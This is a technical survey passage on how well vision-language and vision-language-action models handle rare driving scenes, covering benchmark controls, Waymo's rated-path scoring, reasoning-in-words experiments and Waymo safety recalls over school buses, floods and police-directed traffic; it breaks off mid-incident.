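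In a typical design, a vision encoder turns each image into tokens, and a language model processes them together with the question. In an invented example, a storm has brought down a power line, which lies across the lane 30 metres ahead. The question is what the car should do. A good answer would be that the line may be live, so the car should stop well short of it. A model can go wrong in three quite different ways:

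| Failure | Example of a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Not seeing the object | The lane is clear, so the car can continue |
| Misjudging distance or motion | A power line lies 80 metres ahead, so the car can slow down gently |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | A power line lies 30 metres ahead, but it is thin enough to drive over |

The scene combines familiar parts in a new way, but the model has to identify those parts in a picture before it can combine them.

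### How scores mislead

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduces DriveBench, a benchmark that tests whether models base their answers on the picture. It has four groups of questions, 1,261 in total, about 200 moments of recorded driving. Perception questions ask what objects are around the car and how they are moving, and prediction questions ask what those objects will do next. Planning questions ask which actions would be safe or dangerous, and behaviour questions ask how the car will steer and how fast it will go.

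The questions come from an existing collection, DriveLM, in which 78.6% of the behaviour answers were "Going Ahead". A program that ignored the pictures and always gave this answer would score 78.6%. Xie and colleagues picked their 200 moments to make the answers more balanced.

Open questions have no fixed options, so another language model, GPT-3.5, graded the answers. Its grades depended heavily on the information it was given. In one example, an answer scored 86 out of 100 when GPT-3.5 had only the marking scheme and the correct answer. The score fell to 65 when it also had the question, and to 60 with a description of the object in the scene.

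Generic advice can also earn high marks. In an example from Xie and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 0 points for describing how a vehicle was moving in a blurred scene, but 87 for explaining what could cause a collision there. The second answer mostly warned against sudden acceleration and lane changes and recommended a steady speed, which is sensible advice in almost any traffic.

### Taking the picture away

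DriveBench's most informative test replaces the picture with a black image and leaves the question unchanged. If a model still scores as well as before, its score is no evidence that it used the picture. These are the results for the multiple-choice perception questions, which have three options:

| Model | With the picture | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
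| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion weights | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion weights | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion weights | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |
| People | 93.3% | – |

With 200 questions, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so the small differences in the first three rows could be due to chance. But the gap of more than 30 points between people and every model is far too large to be chance.

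The models could guess because the questions contain clues. One question is, "What is the moving status of object at (480, 520)?" Without a picture, a model can infer from this position, near the middle of the image, that the object is probably a vehicle in the lane ahead and is going straight. LLaVA-1.5 scored 50% by consistently answering "Going Ahead", which doesn't depend on the clues. The score suggests that this was the right answer to about half the questions, even after the rebalancing.

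A simple model shows how much the baseline matters. Suppose that a system reads the answer from the picture in a share s of cases and otherwise guesses with success rate g. Its accuracy is then

a = s + (1 − s)g, so s = (a − g) / (1 − g)

If GPT-4o guesses at random among three options when it can't read the answer from the picture (g = 33%), its 59% score implies that it read the answer nearly 40% of the time. If it could score 50% by always saying "Going Ahead", the share falls to 18%. With its own score on black images as the baseline, the share falls to zero. The true share may be higher, since a model may guess differently when it has a picture, but the usual comparison with random guessing clearly overstates it.

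A large drop in score without the picture is a better sign than no drop. The larger Qwen2-VL model scored below random guessing on black images, perhaps because it often declined to choose an option. Declining would be the right response to a black image, but it counts as a mistake in the score. This model did no better than GPT-4o when it had the picture.

The open questions showed a similar pattern. GPT-4o's graded score for planning was 75.8 with the picture and 73.2 without it. Xie and colleagues also degraded the pictures in 15 ways, including fog, darkness, water on the lens and transmission errors. People's graded score on behaviour questions fell from 69.5 to 54.1, while GPT-4o's barely changed, from 45.4 to 44.3. The results with black images suggest that GPT-4o's score held steady because it made little use of the pictures, rather than because it was robust to the degradation.

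Ten of the twelve models tested in DriveBench were general models, and the other two had special training on driving. All are now old, and the scenes were mostly ordinary. Degrading the pictures changed how the scenes looked but not what was in them, so the benchmark is a poor test of how models handle mattresses or fallen power lines. It remains useful mainly for its control, which tests whether models can answer without the picture, because a model that can do so will give the usual answer even when the scene is unusual.

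### Recognising what matters

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Drive-P2D*, ask separate questions about objects, the scene and the decision, which helps to locate failures. Experienced drivers wrote the answers to 6,650 questions about pictures from front cameras. The main test was zero-shot, and none of these three models had special training on driving:

| Question | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen, 72 billion weights |
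|---|---|---|---|
| Which object matters most? | 67.5% | 62.9% | 68.1% |
| What state is a given object in? | 73.7% | 74.4% | 68.2% |
| What are the weather and the light like? | 92.5% | 76.7% | 77.2% |
| Are there special factors, such as roadworks or an accident? | 46.4% | 25.6% | 37.6% |
| What is the best action? | 57.0% | 49.5% | 54.7% |
| How safe is a proposed action? | 51.9% | 55.1% | 38.2% |

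The models were weakest at spotting special factors, the task closest to understanding an unfamiliar scene. The question format explains only part of this weakness. Questions about special factors can have several right answers, while those about objects and decisions have one, but the weather questions also allow several answers and the models did much better on them.

Tests on video of winter driving show a similar contrast. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Traffic Scene Understanding in Inclement Winter Weather* (Awad, Kosireddy and colleagues, 2026) tested closed and open models on 509 dashcam-style clips, with and without snow and with and without hazardous events. The models recognised winter weather with 97% to 99% accuracy, but accidents with only 51% to 79%. Snow covers most of the picture, while an accident may occupy a small part of it for a few seconds. Giving the models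 five frames per second instead of one generally improved their descriptions, so at the lower rate they were probably missing some information about movement.

*Are Vision LLMs Road-Ready?*, a 2025 benchmark of safety-critical driving video, tested 14 models with up to 72 billion parameters, and none exceeded 40% accuracy.

A rare road scene may still be familiar to the model being tested. *Fine-Grained Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a benchmark that tests zero-shot generalisation on 29 tasks and is built from 12 public datasets. Two of these, CODA and CODA2022, focus on unusual road situations. The pictures were online before the benchmark existed, so a model may have trained on them.

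### Judging distance and motion

A model must locate a power line correctly as well as recognise it. At 50 km/h, a car reaches an object 28 metres away in two seconds, but if the model estimates the distance at 40 metres, the car seems to have nearly three seconds.

Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested five recent models with at most 10 billion weights, a limit they chose because a car has little time and computing power. Three were general models and two had trained on driving. One of the latter, Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5, is a vision-language-action model, which also outputs a path for the vehicle. The table shows accuracy on clear pictures:

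| Model | Special training on driving | French driving-theory questions | Objects, counts and directions | Distance and heading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | No | 55.8% | 42.1% | 18.1% |
| Gemma4-E4B | No | 55.2% | 38.0% | 13.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | No | 53.8% | 44.5% | 11.7% |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | Yes | 50.4% | 35.3% | 8.9% |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | Yes | 45.5% | 50.0% | 9.5% |

In the last column, an answer counted as correct if it was within 25% of the true distance and 10 degrees of the true heading. A model is much less likely to guess such a number correctly than the answer to a theory question with two to four options, so the columns are not directly comparable. Even so, a system that falls outside these generous limits more than 80% of the time can't measure how far away an obstacle is.

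Mammen and colleagues also added glare, fog, motion blur or an obstruction on the lens. These changed accuracy on the theory questions by no more than about 2 points. On questions about objects, glare lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy from 42.1% to 29.5% and affected three of the other four models, so the newer models use the picture for some questions. The stable scores on theory questions are harder to interpret, because general knowledge of traffic rules may be enough to answer many of them and the researchers did not test the models without pictures.

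They also tried a method that finds the parts of the picture a model attends to and highlights them. It raised Alpamayo's accuracy by 7 to 8 points on the theory and object questions but lowered it by 4 points on distance and heading. The researchers point out that highlighting adds no information about movement over time. It can therefore help a model notice an object without helping it judge where the object is going.

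*Qwen-Drive-1.0* suggests that this weakness arises because training on written questions and answers about traffic does not directly require a model to represent depth or layout. The model can therefore describe a scene fluently and still be imprecise about space. The Qwen team added a component to a general model with 4 billion weights and trained the component to locate objects in three dimensions. Training only this component gave limited results, which suggests that too little spatial information was available from the general model's internal representations. The team therefore also trained the vision encoder and the language model on the task.

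### From a correct description to a wrong decision

Tang and colleagues found little sign that two Qwen models were more likely to choose the right action in a scene when they answered the object questions about it correctly. We would expect such a link if better perception led to better decisions. Most correlations between the scores for different tasks lay between −0.2 and 0.2. Even a correlation of 0.2 means that one score accounts for only 4% of the variance in the other.

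They also compared 60 pairs of nearly identical pictures. If a model chooses the right action with probability p and its mistakes are independent, it should get both pictures in a pair right with probability p². At 57% accuracy, that is about 32%. Almost every model did worse than this. One explanation is that the models react to the general look of a street, so they give the same answer to two similar pictures even when the correct actions differ.

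The models' written reasoning offers more direct evidence. Tang and colleagues classified the errors of the two Qwen models into nine types. Faulty logic was the most common, followed by missed or misread visual cues, then invented objects. A model from another family, InternVL with 38 billion weights, made a reasoning error that better vision would not have fixed. It sorted the options for special factors into categories such as weather and lighting, and then treated one choice from each as required, even where none was correct.

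This count has limits because a chain of thought may not show how a model reached its answer, and because the errors are hard to classify. A small model that the team trained to classify them matched the reference labels exactly in only 65% of cases.

In the most dangerous scenes, the leading models did better on decision questions than they did overall. Tang and colleagues attribute this to better use of conspicuous objects and signs of risk. It may also be easier to choose an action when the danger is obvious, since slowing down will often be right. Adding solved examples to the prompt produced small gains in some models, mostly large ones, and losses in others.

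### Does training on driving data help?

Training a model on driving data often helps it answer the kinds of questions the data covers. In *Are Vision LLMs Road-Ready?*, such training raised the accuracy of selected models by 5 to 11 percentage points. The Qwen team reports that its driving model answers questions about driving scenes clearly better than the general model it came from.

The gains may not carry over to other questions or roads. Dolphins, a model trained mainly on one collection of driving video, scored 8.8 out of 100 for behaviour on DriveBench, whose pictures come from another collection. All ten general models scored higher. The other driving-trained model, DriveLM-Agent, was trained on the same kind of question as the test. It did very well when a program compared its wording with the reference answers, but fell behind GPT-4o and the larger Qwen2-VL when GPT-3.5 graded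 the content. Xie and colleagues concluded that it had mainly learned the format of the answers.

Such training can also erase the general knowledge that made the model attractive for rare scenes. To prevent this, the Qwen team mixed general pictures and questions into the driving data, and reports that the model largely kept its general abilities.

### Which failure is most common?

On the available evidence, wrong conclusions are the most common failure, ahead of missed objects and cues. This ranking rests mainly on two Qwen models' errors on multiple-choice questions about single pictures. Such questions rarely require an exact distance, so measurement errors can go undetected. When Mammen and colleagues asked for distances and headings, the models failed far more often than on any other set of questions. No benchmark covered here tests noticing, measuring and drawing conclusions on the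 same unfamiliar scenes at comparable difficulty.

Newer models have not closed the gap at the sizes that Mammen and colleagues consider practical for a car. We don't know whether the largest models of 2026 have closed it, because none of these benchmarks included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 4 Argon. Their progress on unfamiliar games makes it plausible that they have improved at drawing conclusions. It is weaker evidence that they have improved at judging distances, because a game on a grid gives the exact position of every object.

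## Does reasoning in words help a car drive in rare situations?

A correct description of a fallen power line helps a car only if it leads to a path that stops short of the line. Vision-language-action models attempt both steps. Like vision-language models, they take camera images and text as input, but they also output a path for the vehicle. Some write a chain of thought before the path and others output the path directly, so researchers can compare them to see whether the written reasoning improves the driving.

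### From camera images to a path

Hu and colleagues summarise the design in one formula:

a = H(F(x))

Here x is the system's input at a given moment, typically images from six to eight cameras, the car's speed and steering angle, and a route instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection". F is a vision-language model that combines these inputs, and H, the action head, converts the result into an action a, often a list of waypoints (positions the car should reach at fixed times).

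Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and the power line is 30 metres ahead. With one waypoint per second, a safe output might be (8, 0), (13, 0), (16, 0) and (17, 0), where the first number is the distance ahead in metres and the second is the distance to the left. Conventional control software then operates the brakes and steering to follow these points.

An action head can write the coordinates as text, calculate them directly as numbers, or choose among ready-made candidate paths. It can also use diffusion, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a path. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, point out a drawback of coordinates in text form. Ordinary language-model training checks only how probable the model made the right token. If the right distance is 17 metres, 18 counts as just as wrong as 71. They trained their own model, Max-V1,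 to reduce the squared distance between each predicted waypoint w′ and the recorded one w:

L = Σ ‖w − w′‖²

The model writes a chain of thought after receiving the images and before producing the waypoints. In the power-line scene, it might write that a cable lies across the lane, that it may be live, and that the car should stop. The waypoints can then depend on that conclusion. Many systems write a meta-action, a short driving instruction such as "slow down and stop before the cable", in addition to the chain of thought or in place of it.

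In some systems, one model both reasons and plans the path. Others are dual systems, in which a slow vision-language model guides a faster planner.

### Waymo's collection of rare scenes

Waymo has released recordings meant to test such systems in situations that are rare in ordinary driving data. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,021 driving segments, each with images from eight cameras, the car's recent motion and a route command (straight, left or right). Developers get 2,037 segments for training and 479 for validation. The other 1,505 form the test set, and Waymo withholds the last eight seconds of each. The paper gives a total of about 12 hours, although 4,021 segments of 20 seconds would come to about 22 hours.

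Waymo found the scenes with hand-written rules and a multimodal language model, and people then reviewed the results. To measure how selective this was, the researchers applied it to 6,391,012 miles of driving logs. The automatic search kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Reviewers accepted roughly 30% of those, which leaves about 0.03% of the original distance. The segments fall into 11 categories:

| Category | Example of what it covers |
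|---|---|
| Construction | Roadworks force a change of route |
| Intersections | Another driver ignores the traffic lights |
| Pedestrians | Someone crosses in poor visibility |
| Cyclists | A cyclist loses control nearby |
| Multi-lane manoeuvres | A blocked vehicle ahead forces a lane change |
| Single-lane manoeuvres | A parked car's door opens in a narrow street |
| Cut-ins | An oncoming vehicle crosses the car's path |
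| Foreign object debris | An animal, broken glass or a flooded road |
| Special vehicles | An emergency vehicle blocks the road |
| Spotlight | Scenes that Waymo selected by hand or found by searching for unusual objects with Gemini |
| Others | Scenes that fit none of the above |

These scenes are rare, but most are not wholly novel. On the scale of novelty used earlier, they are probably new combinations of familiar parts. To write a rule that finds animals on the road, for example, someone must already have anticipated them. A model trained on the 2,037 training segments has also been trained on scenes of the same kind, so the task is familiar even if the prompt is zero-shot. "Spotlight" and "Others" are the most likely to contain something truly strange. Some test segments also come from cities not in the training data.

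### How Waymo scores a path

Many driving benchmarks use average displacement error, the average distance between the planned path and the recorded one. This is a poor measure when several paths would be safe. If the recorded driver steered around a mattress, a plan to stop in front of it gets a large error.

Waymo's alternative, the Rater Feedback Score, is based on human judgements. A rater finds the moment when the critical event becomes visible. Software proposes up to 64 paths from that moment and narrows them down, usually to fewer than 12. The rater picks three, including at least one they consider safe and feasible, and marks them from 0 to 10. Each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a problem with safety, the law or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency.

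The benchmark then compares a model's path with the rated paths after 3 and 5 seconds. For a rated path with mark s, the score at each time is

s · 0.1^max(m − 1, 0), with m = max(Δ_lat / τ_lat, Δ_lng / τ_lng)

Δ_lat and Δ_lng are the sideways and lengthwise errors, and τ_lat and τ_lng are the permitted limits. A path within both limits gets the full mark s. Outside them, the score falls by a factor of ten for each further multiple of the limit. When the rated path starts at 11 m/s (about 40 km/h) or more, the limits are:

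| Time | Sideways | Lengthwise |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.0 m | 4.0 m |
| 5 seconds | 1.8 m | 7.2 m |

Suppose a rated path has a mark of 10 and, at this speed, a model's path is 1.5 metres off it sideways and 3 metres off lengthwise after 3 seconds. The sideways error is 1.5 times its limit and the lengthwise error is 0.75 times its limit, so m = 1.5 and the score is 10 · 0.1^0.5 = 3.16. If the model's path is back within the limits after 5 seconds, it scores 10 there, and the average is (3.16 + 10) / 2 = 6.58. The limits are smaller at lower speeds. Below 1.4 m/s they are half as large, and the same error after 3 seconds would score only 0.1.

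The benchmark uses the rated path that gives the best score and raises any final result below 4 to 4. A plan that matches a path marked 1 therefore gets the same score as one that is unlike anything the raters marked. *Towards Zero-Shot Transfer Across Embodiments For Driving VLAs* (Azevedo, Sabatini and colleagues, 2026) quotes a score of only 8.13 for the recorded drives, which leaves little room to separate good systems. A model that scores 8.1 on 99 segments and 4 on one averages 8.06, so a serious mistake in one scene out of a hundred lowers the average by about 0.04 points.

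### Entries with and without written reasoning

Waymo ran a public competition on the test segments. Xu and colleagues compare five entries built on language or diffusion models:

| Entry | Score | Reasons in words | Data besides WOD-E2E | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 7.986 | Yes | CoVLA | Rewards the Rater Feedback Score |
| UniPlan | 7.779 | No | nuPlan | None reported |
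| HMVLM | 7.736 | Yes | None | None |
| DiffusionLTF | 7.717 | No | CARLA, NAVSIM, an older Waymo set | None reported |
| AutoVLA | 7.556 | Yes | nuPlan, nuScenes | Rewards a small displacement error |

Models that reason in words came first, third and last. Their scores averaged 7.76, compared with 7.75 for the two diffusion models. Some of the gaps between models are small enough to be chance. If scores vary by about 2 points from segment to segment, the standard error over 1,505 segments is 2 / √1505 ≈ 0.05, which is more than the difference between UniPlan and HMVLM.

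Even a large gap between the groups would not isolate the effect of reasoning. The three reasoning models all build on Qwen2.5, while the diffusion models have a different architecture, so the gap could come from written reasoning, the pretrained language model or both. The reasoning models also differ from one another in their training data, the style of their reasoning examples and their rewards. Xu and colleagues stress the reward, since Poutine was trained on the same score that decided the ranking. But Azevedo and colleagues list Poutine at 7.909 before reinforcement learning, so that stage accounts for only 0.08 of its 0.43-point lead over AutoVLA.

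Xu and colleagues also suggest that a chain of thought helps a model benefit from mixed datasets, because abstract driving knowledge transfers even when the cameras differ. The evidence for this is weak. HMVLM used no additional data and still outscored AutoVLA, which used two additional datasets.

Results from 2026 weaken the suggestion further. Azevedo and colleagues trained a Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion weights to output coordinates without any written reasoning. It scored 7.873 after training on WOD-E2E alone and 7.939 with two more datasets, slightly above Poutine's score before reinforcement learning. They describe the two architectures as similar, but the language models and the data differ. Written reasoning evidently isn't necessary for a score at this level. The highest test scores they list are 8.046 for a system called NTR and 8.075 for DriveMA-2B, which uses meta-actions.

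### Adding and removing the words

A clean experiment would train the same model on the same data with and without the written reasoning. *HERMES* (Tang, You and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close. In this system, a large vision-language model describes the hazards in each scene and gives planning advice. A smaller planner receives this text together with the images, the car's recent motion and the route command. On the WOD-E2E validation segments, the full system scored 6.81 and a version without the text scored 6.21. The average displacement error over 5 seconds was 1.82 metres with the text and 1.94 without.

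This effect is much larger than the differences between the leading competition entries, but people had checked and corrected the text for the training and validation segments. The version without text also lacked the parts of the network that process text. The experiment shows that accurate hazard descriptions can help a small planner, but not whether a car could produce them reliably. On the test segments, where nobody could check the text, HERMES scored 7.39. The researchers do not report a test score for the version without text.

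The HERMES paper reports this as the best result among the systems it compared, but every entry in the table above scored higher. It lists AutoVLA at 6.94, while Waymo's paper lists it at 7.556. The two figures may come from different submissions, but either way, the HERMES ranking does not cover the whole field.

All five systems in the HERMES comparison scored lowest on "Spotlight", the category of scenes chosen for being unusual. HERMES had its biggest lead there, with 6.44 against 5.76 for the next best system. This lead is consistent with hazard descriptions helping most with strange objects, but the researchers did not test the version without text on each category.

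In *SteerVLA*, Gao, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning in a simulator, where the car's actions affect what happens next. Their system uses two small vision-language models. The first describes the scene, including where other vehicles are and how they move, and then writes a detailed meta-action. The second receives the images and the meta-action, but not the description, and outputs waypoints. The benchmark, Bench2Drive, has 220 scenarios in the CARLA simulator. Its driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for each infraction. If a collision carried a factor of 0.6, a car that finished the route after one collision would score 60.

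| System | Text used in training | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| SimLingo, a single model | Meta-actions | 85.94 |
| SteerVLA, two models | The same meta-actions | 88.81 |
| SteerVLA, two models | More detailed meta-actions and scene descriptions | 90.71 |

Splitting the work between two models added 2.9 points, and the richer text added another 1.9. The richer text both changed the meta-actions and introduced the descriptions, so it's unclear how much the descriptions contributed. For the simulator, the team generated the descriptions from exact object positions and speeds, so a line might give a red car's lane, its direction and its speed to the nearest 0.1 m/s. Learning to write such lines trains a model to measure as much as to reason, and general models did worst at measuring on road scenes.

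Gao and colleagues also picked out 80 routes with rare situations, on which SteerVLA scored 91.91 and SimLingo 83.87. This difference of 8.04 points is not a comparison with and without reasoning, because SimLingo also writes a meta-action before it plans a path. But the results by situation suggest where better reasoning might matter:

| Situation | Routes | SimLingo | SteerVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
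| Construction zone | 10 | 62.7 | 96.5 |
| Blocked intersection | 5 | 76.9 | 100 |
| Traffic accident | 10 | 68.9 | 86.3 |
| Emergency vehicle | 5 | 70.0 | 76.0 |
| Jaywalking pedestrian | 10 | 100 | 95.0 |
| Sudden braking | 5 | 100 | 98.9 |

The first three situations account for 7.9 of the 8.0 points. In all three, something blocks the way, and the car has to work out when and how to get past it. Where the car only had to brake for a pedestrian or a sudden obstacle, SimLingo already had a perfect score and SteerVLA did slightly worse. Each situation has only five or ten routes, so one crash can change a score a lot, and only the largest differences mean much.

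Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 (2025) writes out a chain of causes and effects before it predicts a path. Tang, You and colleagues note that its developers report better generalisation in rare situations. An advantage is less evident on KITScenes LongTail, a 2026 collection of rare scenes with written reasoning traces. Its multi-manoeuvre score, like Waymo's, compares a plan with paths that people have rated. An entry apparently based on the later Alpamayo 1.5 scored 4.31, against 4.61 for Google's general model Gemini 3 Pro. Two models that Azevedo and colleagues trained without written reasoning scored 4.62 and 5.15. The systems differ in many other ways, so these scores don't isolate the effect of written reasoning, but they do show that a small model that outputs only coordinates can score higher than a reasoning model.

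### New vehicles and new cities

KITScenes LongTail has no training set, so the entries did not train on footage from its cameras. Azevedo and colleagues call this zero-shot transfer, in the older sense of "zero-shot" that refers to the training data, not the prompt.

A new vehicle causes trouble because distance in a picture depends on the camera. On a flat road, a point that appears y pixels below the horizon is at a distance of

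Z = f · h / y

where h is the height of the camera and f is its focal length in pixels. Suppose a model learned to drive with cameras 2 metres above the road and f = 1,000. It has learned that an object 50 pixels below the horizon is 40 metres away. On a lower car with the same camera at 1.5 metres, the object in that position is only 30 metres away. The model may recognise it perfectly and still brake too late.

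Azevedo and colleagues tried to teach their model a representation of space that would still work after such a change. During training, they had the model also mark the positions of surrounding vehicles on an overhead map. This extra output isn't needed after training, so it doesn't slow the model down while driving. For a model trained only on WOD-E2E, the mapping task cut displacement error on recordings from Nvidia's vehicles by 10.1%. For a model trained on two datasets, it raised the score on the KITScenes test from 4.62 to 5.15.

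The benefit of the map exercise faded as the training data became more varied. After training on three datasets, the model scored 5.13 on the KITScenes validation scenes without the exercise and 4.84 with it. The model apparently learns much the same thing from seeing more kinds of camera as it does from the exercise. But new recordings also bring new streets and traffic, so these tests don't separate transfer between vehicles from transfer between cities. The gain from the map exercise suggests that geometry is a substantial part of the problem.

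Training a model to drive can also damage the general knowledge that was supposed to help it in rare scenes. The original Qwen model correctly answered 29.2% of a set of questions about traffic scenes. It answered 11.1% after training on WOD-E2E and 7.0% after training on a second driving dataset. A model that answers so few of these questions correctly is unlikely to reason well in words about a scene. Including such questions in the training raised accuracy to 60.2%, partly because the model had then practised the question format.

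Yang and colleagues report that Max-V1 also drives competently on data from vehicles it did not train on. It uses one image from a front camera, with no chain of thought and no information about the car's speed. If the result is correct, some transfer is possible without written reasoning. However, the model was tested on recordings, so its mistakes did not affect what the camera showed next.

### The time it takes to reason

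SteerVLA takes 2.51 seconds to produce an output on a single graphics processor. A car at 50 km/h travels 35 metres in that time, so it would already have passed the point where the waypoints begin. In the simulator, the system produced 20 outputs per simulated second, which is possible only if the simulation pauses for each one. Its good results in construction zones therefore do not account for this delay. Gao and colleagues did not try to make the system faster, but they expect standard techniques to shorten the delay.

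A dual system can hide part of the delay, because the planner keeps updating the path many times per second while the language model generates its next piece of advice. This works well in a construction zone, where advice that is two seconds old is usually still right. But if a child runs into the road, the planner has to react before the language model has finished a sentence. Reasoning in words is therefore most promising in confusing situations that unfold slowly.

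Old or mistaken advice can also mislead the planner. HERMES limits this risk by giving the planning advice a weight of 0.3 when adding it to the planner's representation of the scene. This also reduces the influence of good advice, including advice that could correct the planner's mistake in an unfamiliar scene.

### When the stated reason and the path disagree

A written reason helps only if the car's planned path follows from it. In one simulated scene, a blue vehicle blocked the lane after a right turn. SimLingo and SteerVLA both wrote that the car should slow down to follow it. SteerVLA's waypoints slowed the car at once, but SimLingo's slowed it too late, and the car crashed. A benchmark that graded only the text would have marked both systems correct.

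This is a single example and doesn't show how often such mismatches happen, but the way developers produce the training text gives a reason to expect them. For real recordings, Gao and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite a camera image and the action the car was about to take, and asked it to justify the action. The justification may be sensible, but it did not cause the human driver's action. A model trained on such examples learns to write plausible reasons next to good paths, which is not the same as deriving the path from the reasons.

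SteerVLA's design makes it easier to check part of the link between the words and the car's path. The second model doesn't receive the scene description, so the description can influence the path only through the meta-action. Engineers could change the meta-action from "slow down" to "keep going" and see whether the waypoints change. If they don't, the words aren't affecting the path.

### Good plans on recordings and good driving

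WOD-E2E is an open-loop benchmark, so nothing in a scene reacts to the model's plan. Xu and colleagues chose this form because simulating camera images realistically would have taken too much computing power.

Even two open-loop scores can rank the same entries differently. In the Waymo competition, WayNet had one of the smallest displacement errors but a lower Rater Feedback Score than most entries, and HMVLM had the opposite result. On nuScenes, an older and widely used set of recordings, simple programs that extend the car's previous motion score well without using the images. A model can therefore do well there without understanding anything unusual about a scene.

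SteerVLA's results show how much the type of test can matter. In the simulator, it beat every system it was compared with. On nuScenes, a version with larger language models had an average error of 0.40 metres, while an earlier system, Agent-Driver, had 0.37. The two tests compared it with different systems, so the results don't contradict each other. But the nuScenes figures alone would have given little reason to expect a lead in the simulator.

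The CARLA simulator also has weaknesses. SteerVLA was trained on drives from it, so the simulator's appearance and traffic were familiar, while a real street contains objects and behaviour that nobody programmed. But closed-loop testing did reveal that SteerVLA often failed to recover after a mistake, such as changing lanes too early, probably because its training data was mostly expert driving and contained few mistakes to recover from. An open-loop test would have hidden this problem, because each new scene starts from where the recorded driver was, however bad the model's last plan was.

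## What happened when driverless cars met unusual situations on public roads?

Public roads test a driving system in a closed loop. In the United States, recall reports are the most detailed public accounts of driving systems' failures on those roads. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains that federal law requires manufacturers to report safety defects they find to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), even if they have already fixed them. For a driverless fleet, a recall usually means a software update rather than a visit to a workshop.

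Most of these records concern Waymo. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by Fast Company magazine, reports that Waymo has over 4,000 cars in 15 US cities.

### What controls the cars

Waymo (2024) says its system, the Waymo Driver, controls the vehicle at all times. In a confusing scene, the system can request information from a remote worker, but the reply is only one of its inputs. In its recall reports, the company also mentions sensors, maps, software that predicts what other road users will do, and priorities among the hazards a car has to avoid.

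Waymo's reports on school buses, flooding and construction zones don't mention a language model. The company does use language-derived models in its data work, for example in Gemini searches to collect rare scenes, but that isn't evidence that such a model chose the car's path in any of these incidents. In the school bus report, Waymo writes that the system "reasoned" that it should proceed, which describes the outcome of a calculation and need not involve a chain of thought. The incidents therefore show how a deployed driving system handles unusual traffic, but they shouldn't be counted as failures of zero-shot reasoning.

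Waymo's training data are not public either, so the degrees of novelty given below are judgements about how familiar each situation probably was.

### School buses

In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for stopped school buses with their red lights flashing or stop arms out, then drove on too early. Drivers normally have to wait for these buses because children may be crossing. Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software is designed to keep the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated the waiting car as an obstruction to the bus and moved it out of the way.

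The first known case was on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, and Waymo updated the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The recall in December covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault but no collisions.

A stopped school bus is at most a new instance of a familiar situation, since buses stop like this every school day. The change was in the software. The feature that made cars clear the way for buses predated the August release and had not caused this behaviour before. A distribution shift can evidently arise inside a system when an update to one component changes the inputs of another.

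Waymo's software fix does not seem to have stopped its cars from illegally passing school buses. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 cases, at least five of them after Waymo assured it the software was fixed. In one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into nearly 3,000 vehicles in November 2026, and most of the violations had happened after the date Waymo gave for the remedy. The later violations don't prove that the original fault persisted, because a car may pass a school bus for other reasons, such as failing to detect the stop arm.

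### A flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of 40 mph road in San Antonio. Waymo reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. The flood swept it away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. Traffic Technology Today describes another empty Waymo car that had to be pulled out of high water on 4 April.

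The car in San Antonio detected the hazard, but it may have misjudged the depth or drawn the wrong conclusion. Waymo's report doesn't establish which. A flooded road is a new combination of two familiar things, roads and water. The combination is dangerous because slowing down is a good response to a puddle or heavy rain, but not to water that can carry a car off the road.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, it narrowed their operational design domain on the day of the incident, using weather controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads that might flood. This did not make the cars better at judging floods. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that in May Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets. By October, Waymo said it had fixed the problem, according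 to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026).

### An officer out of sight

The clearest case of a new combination happened on 8 May 2026, at an intersection where police officers were directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that a Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer. When the intersection looked clear, the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

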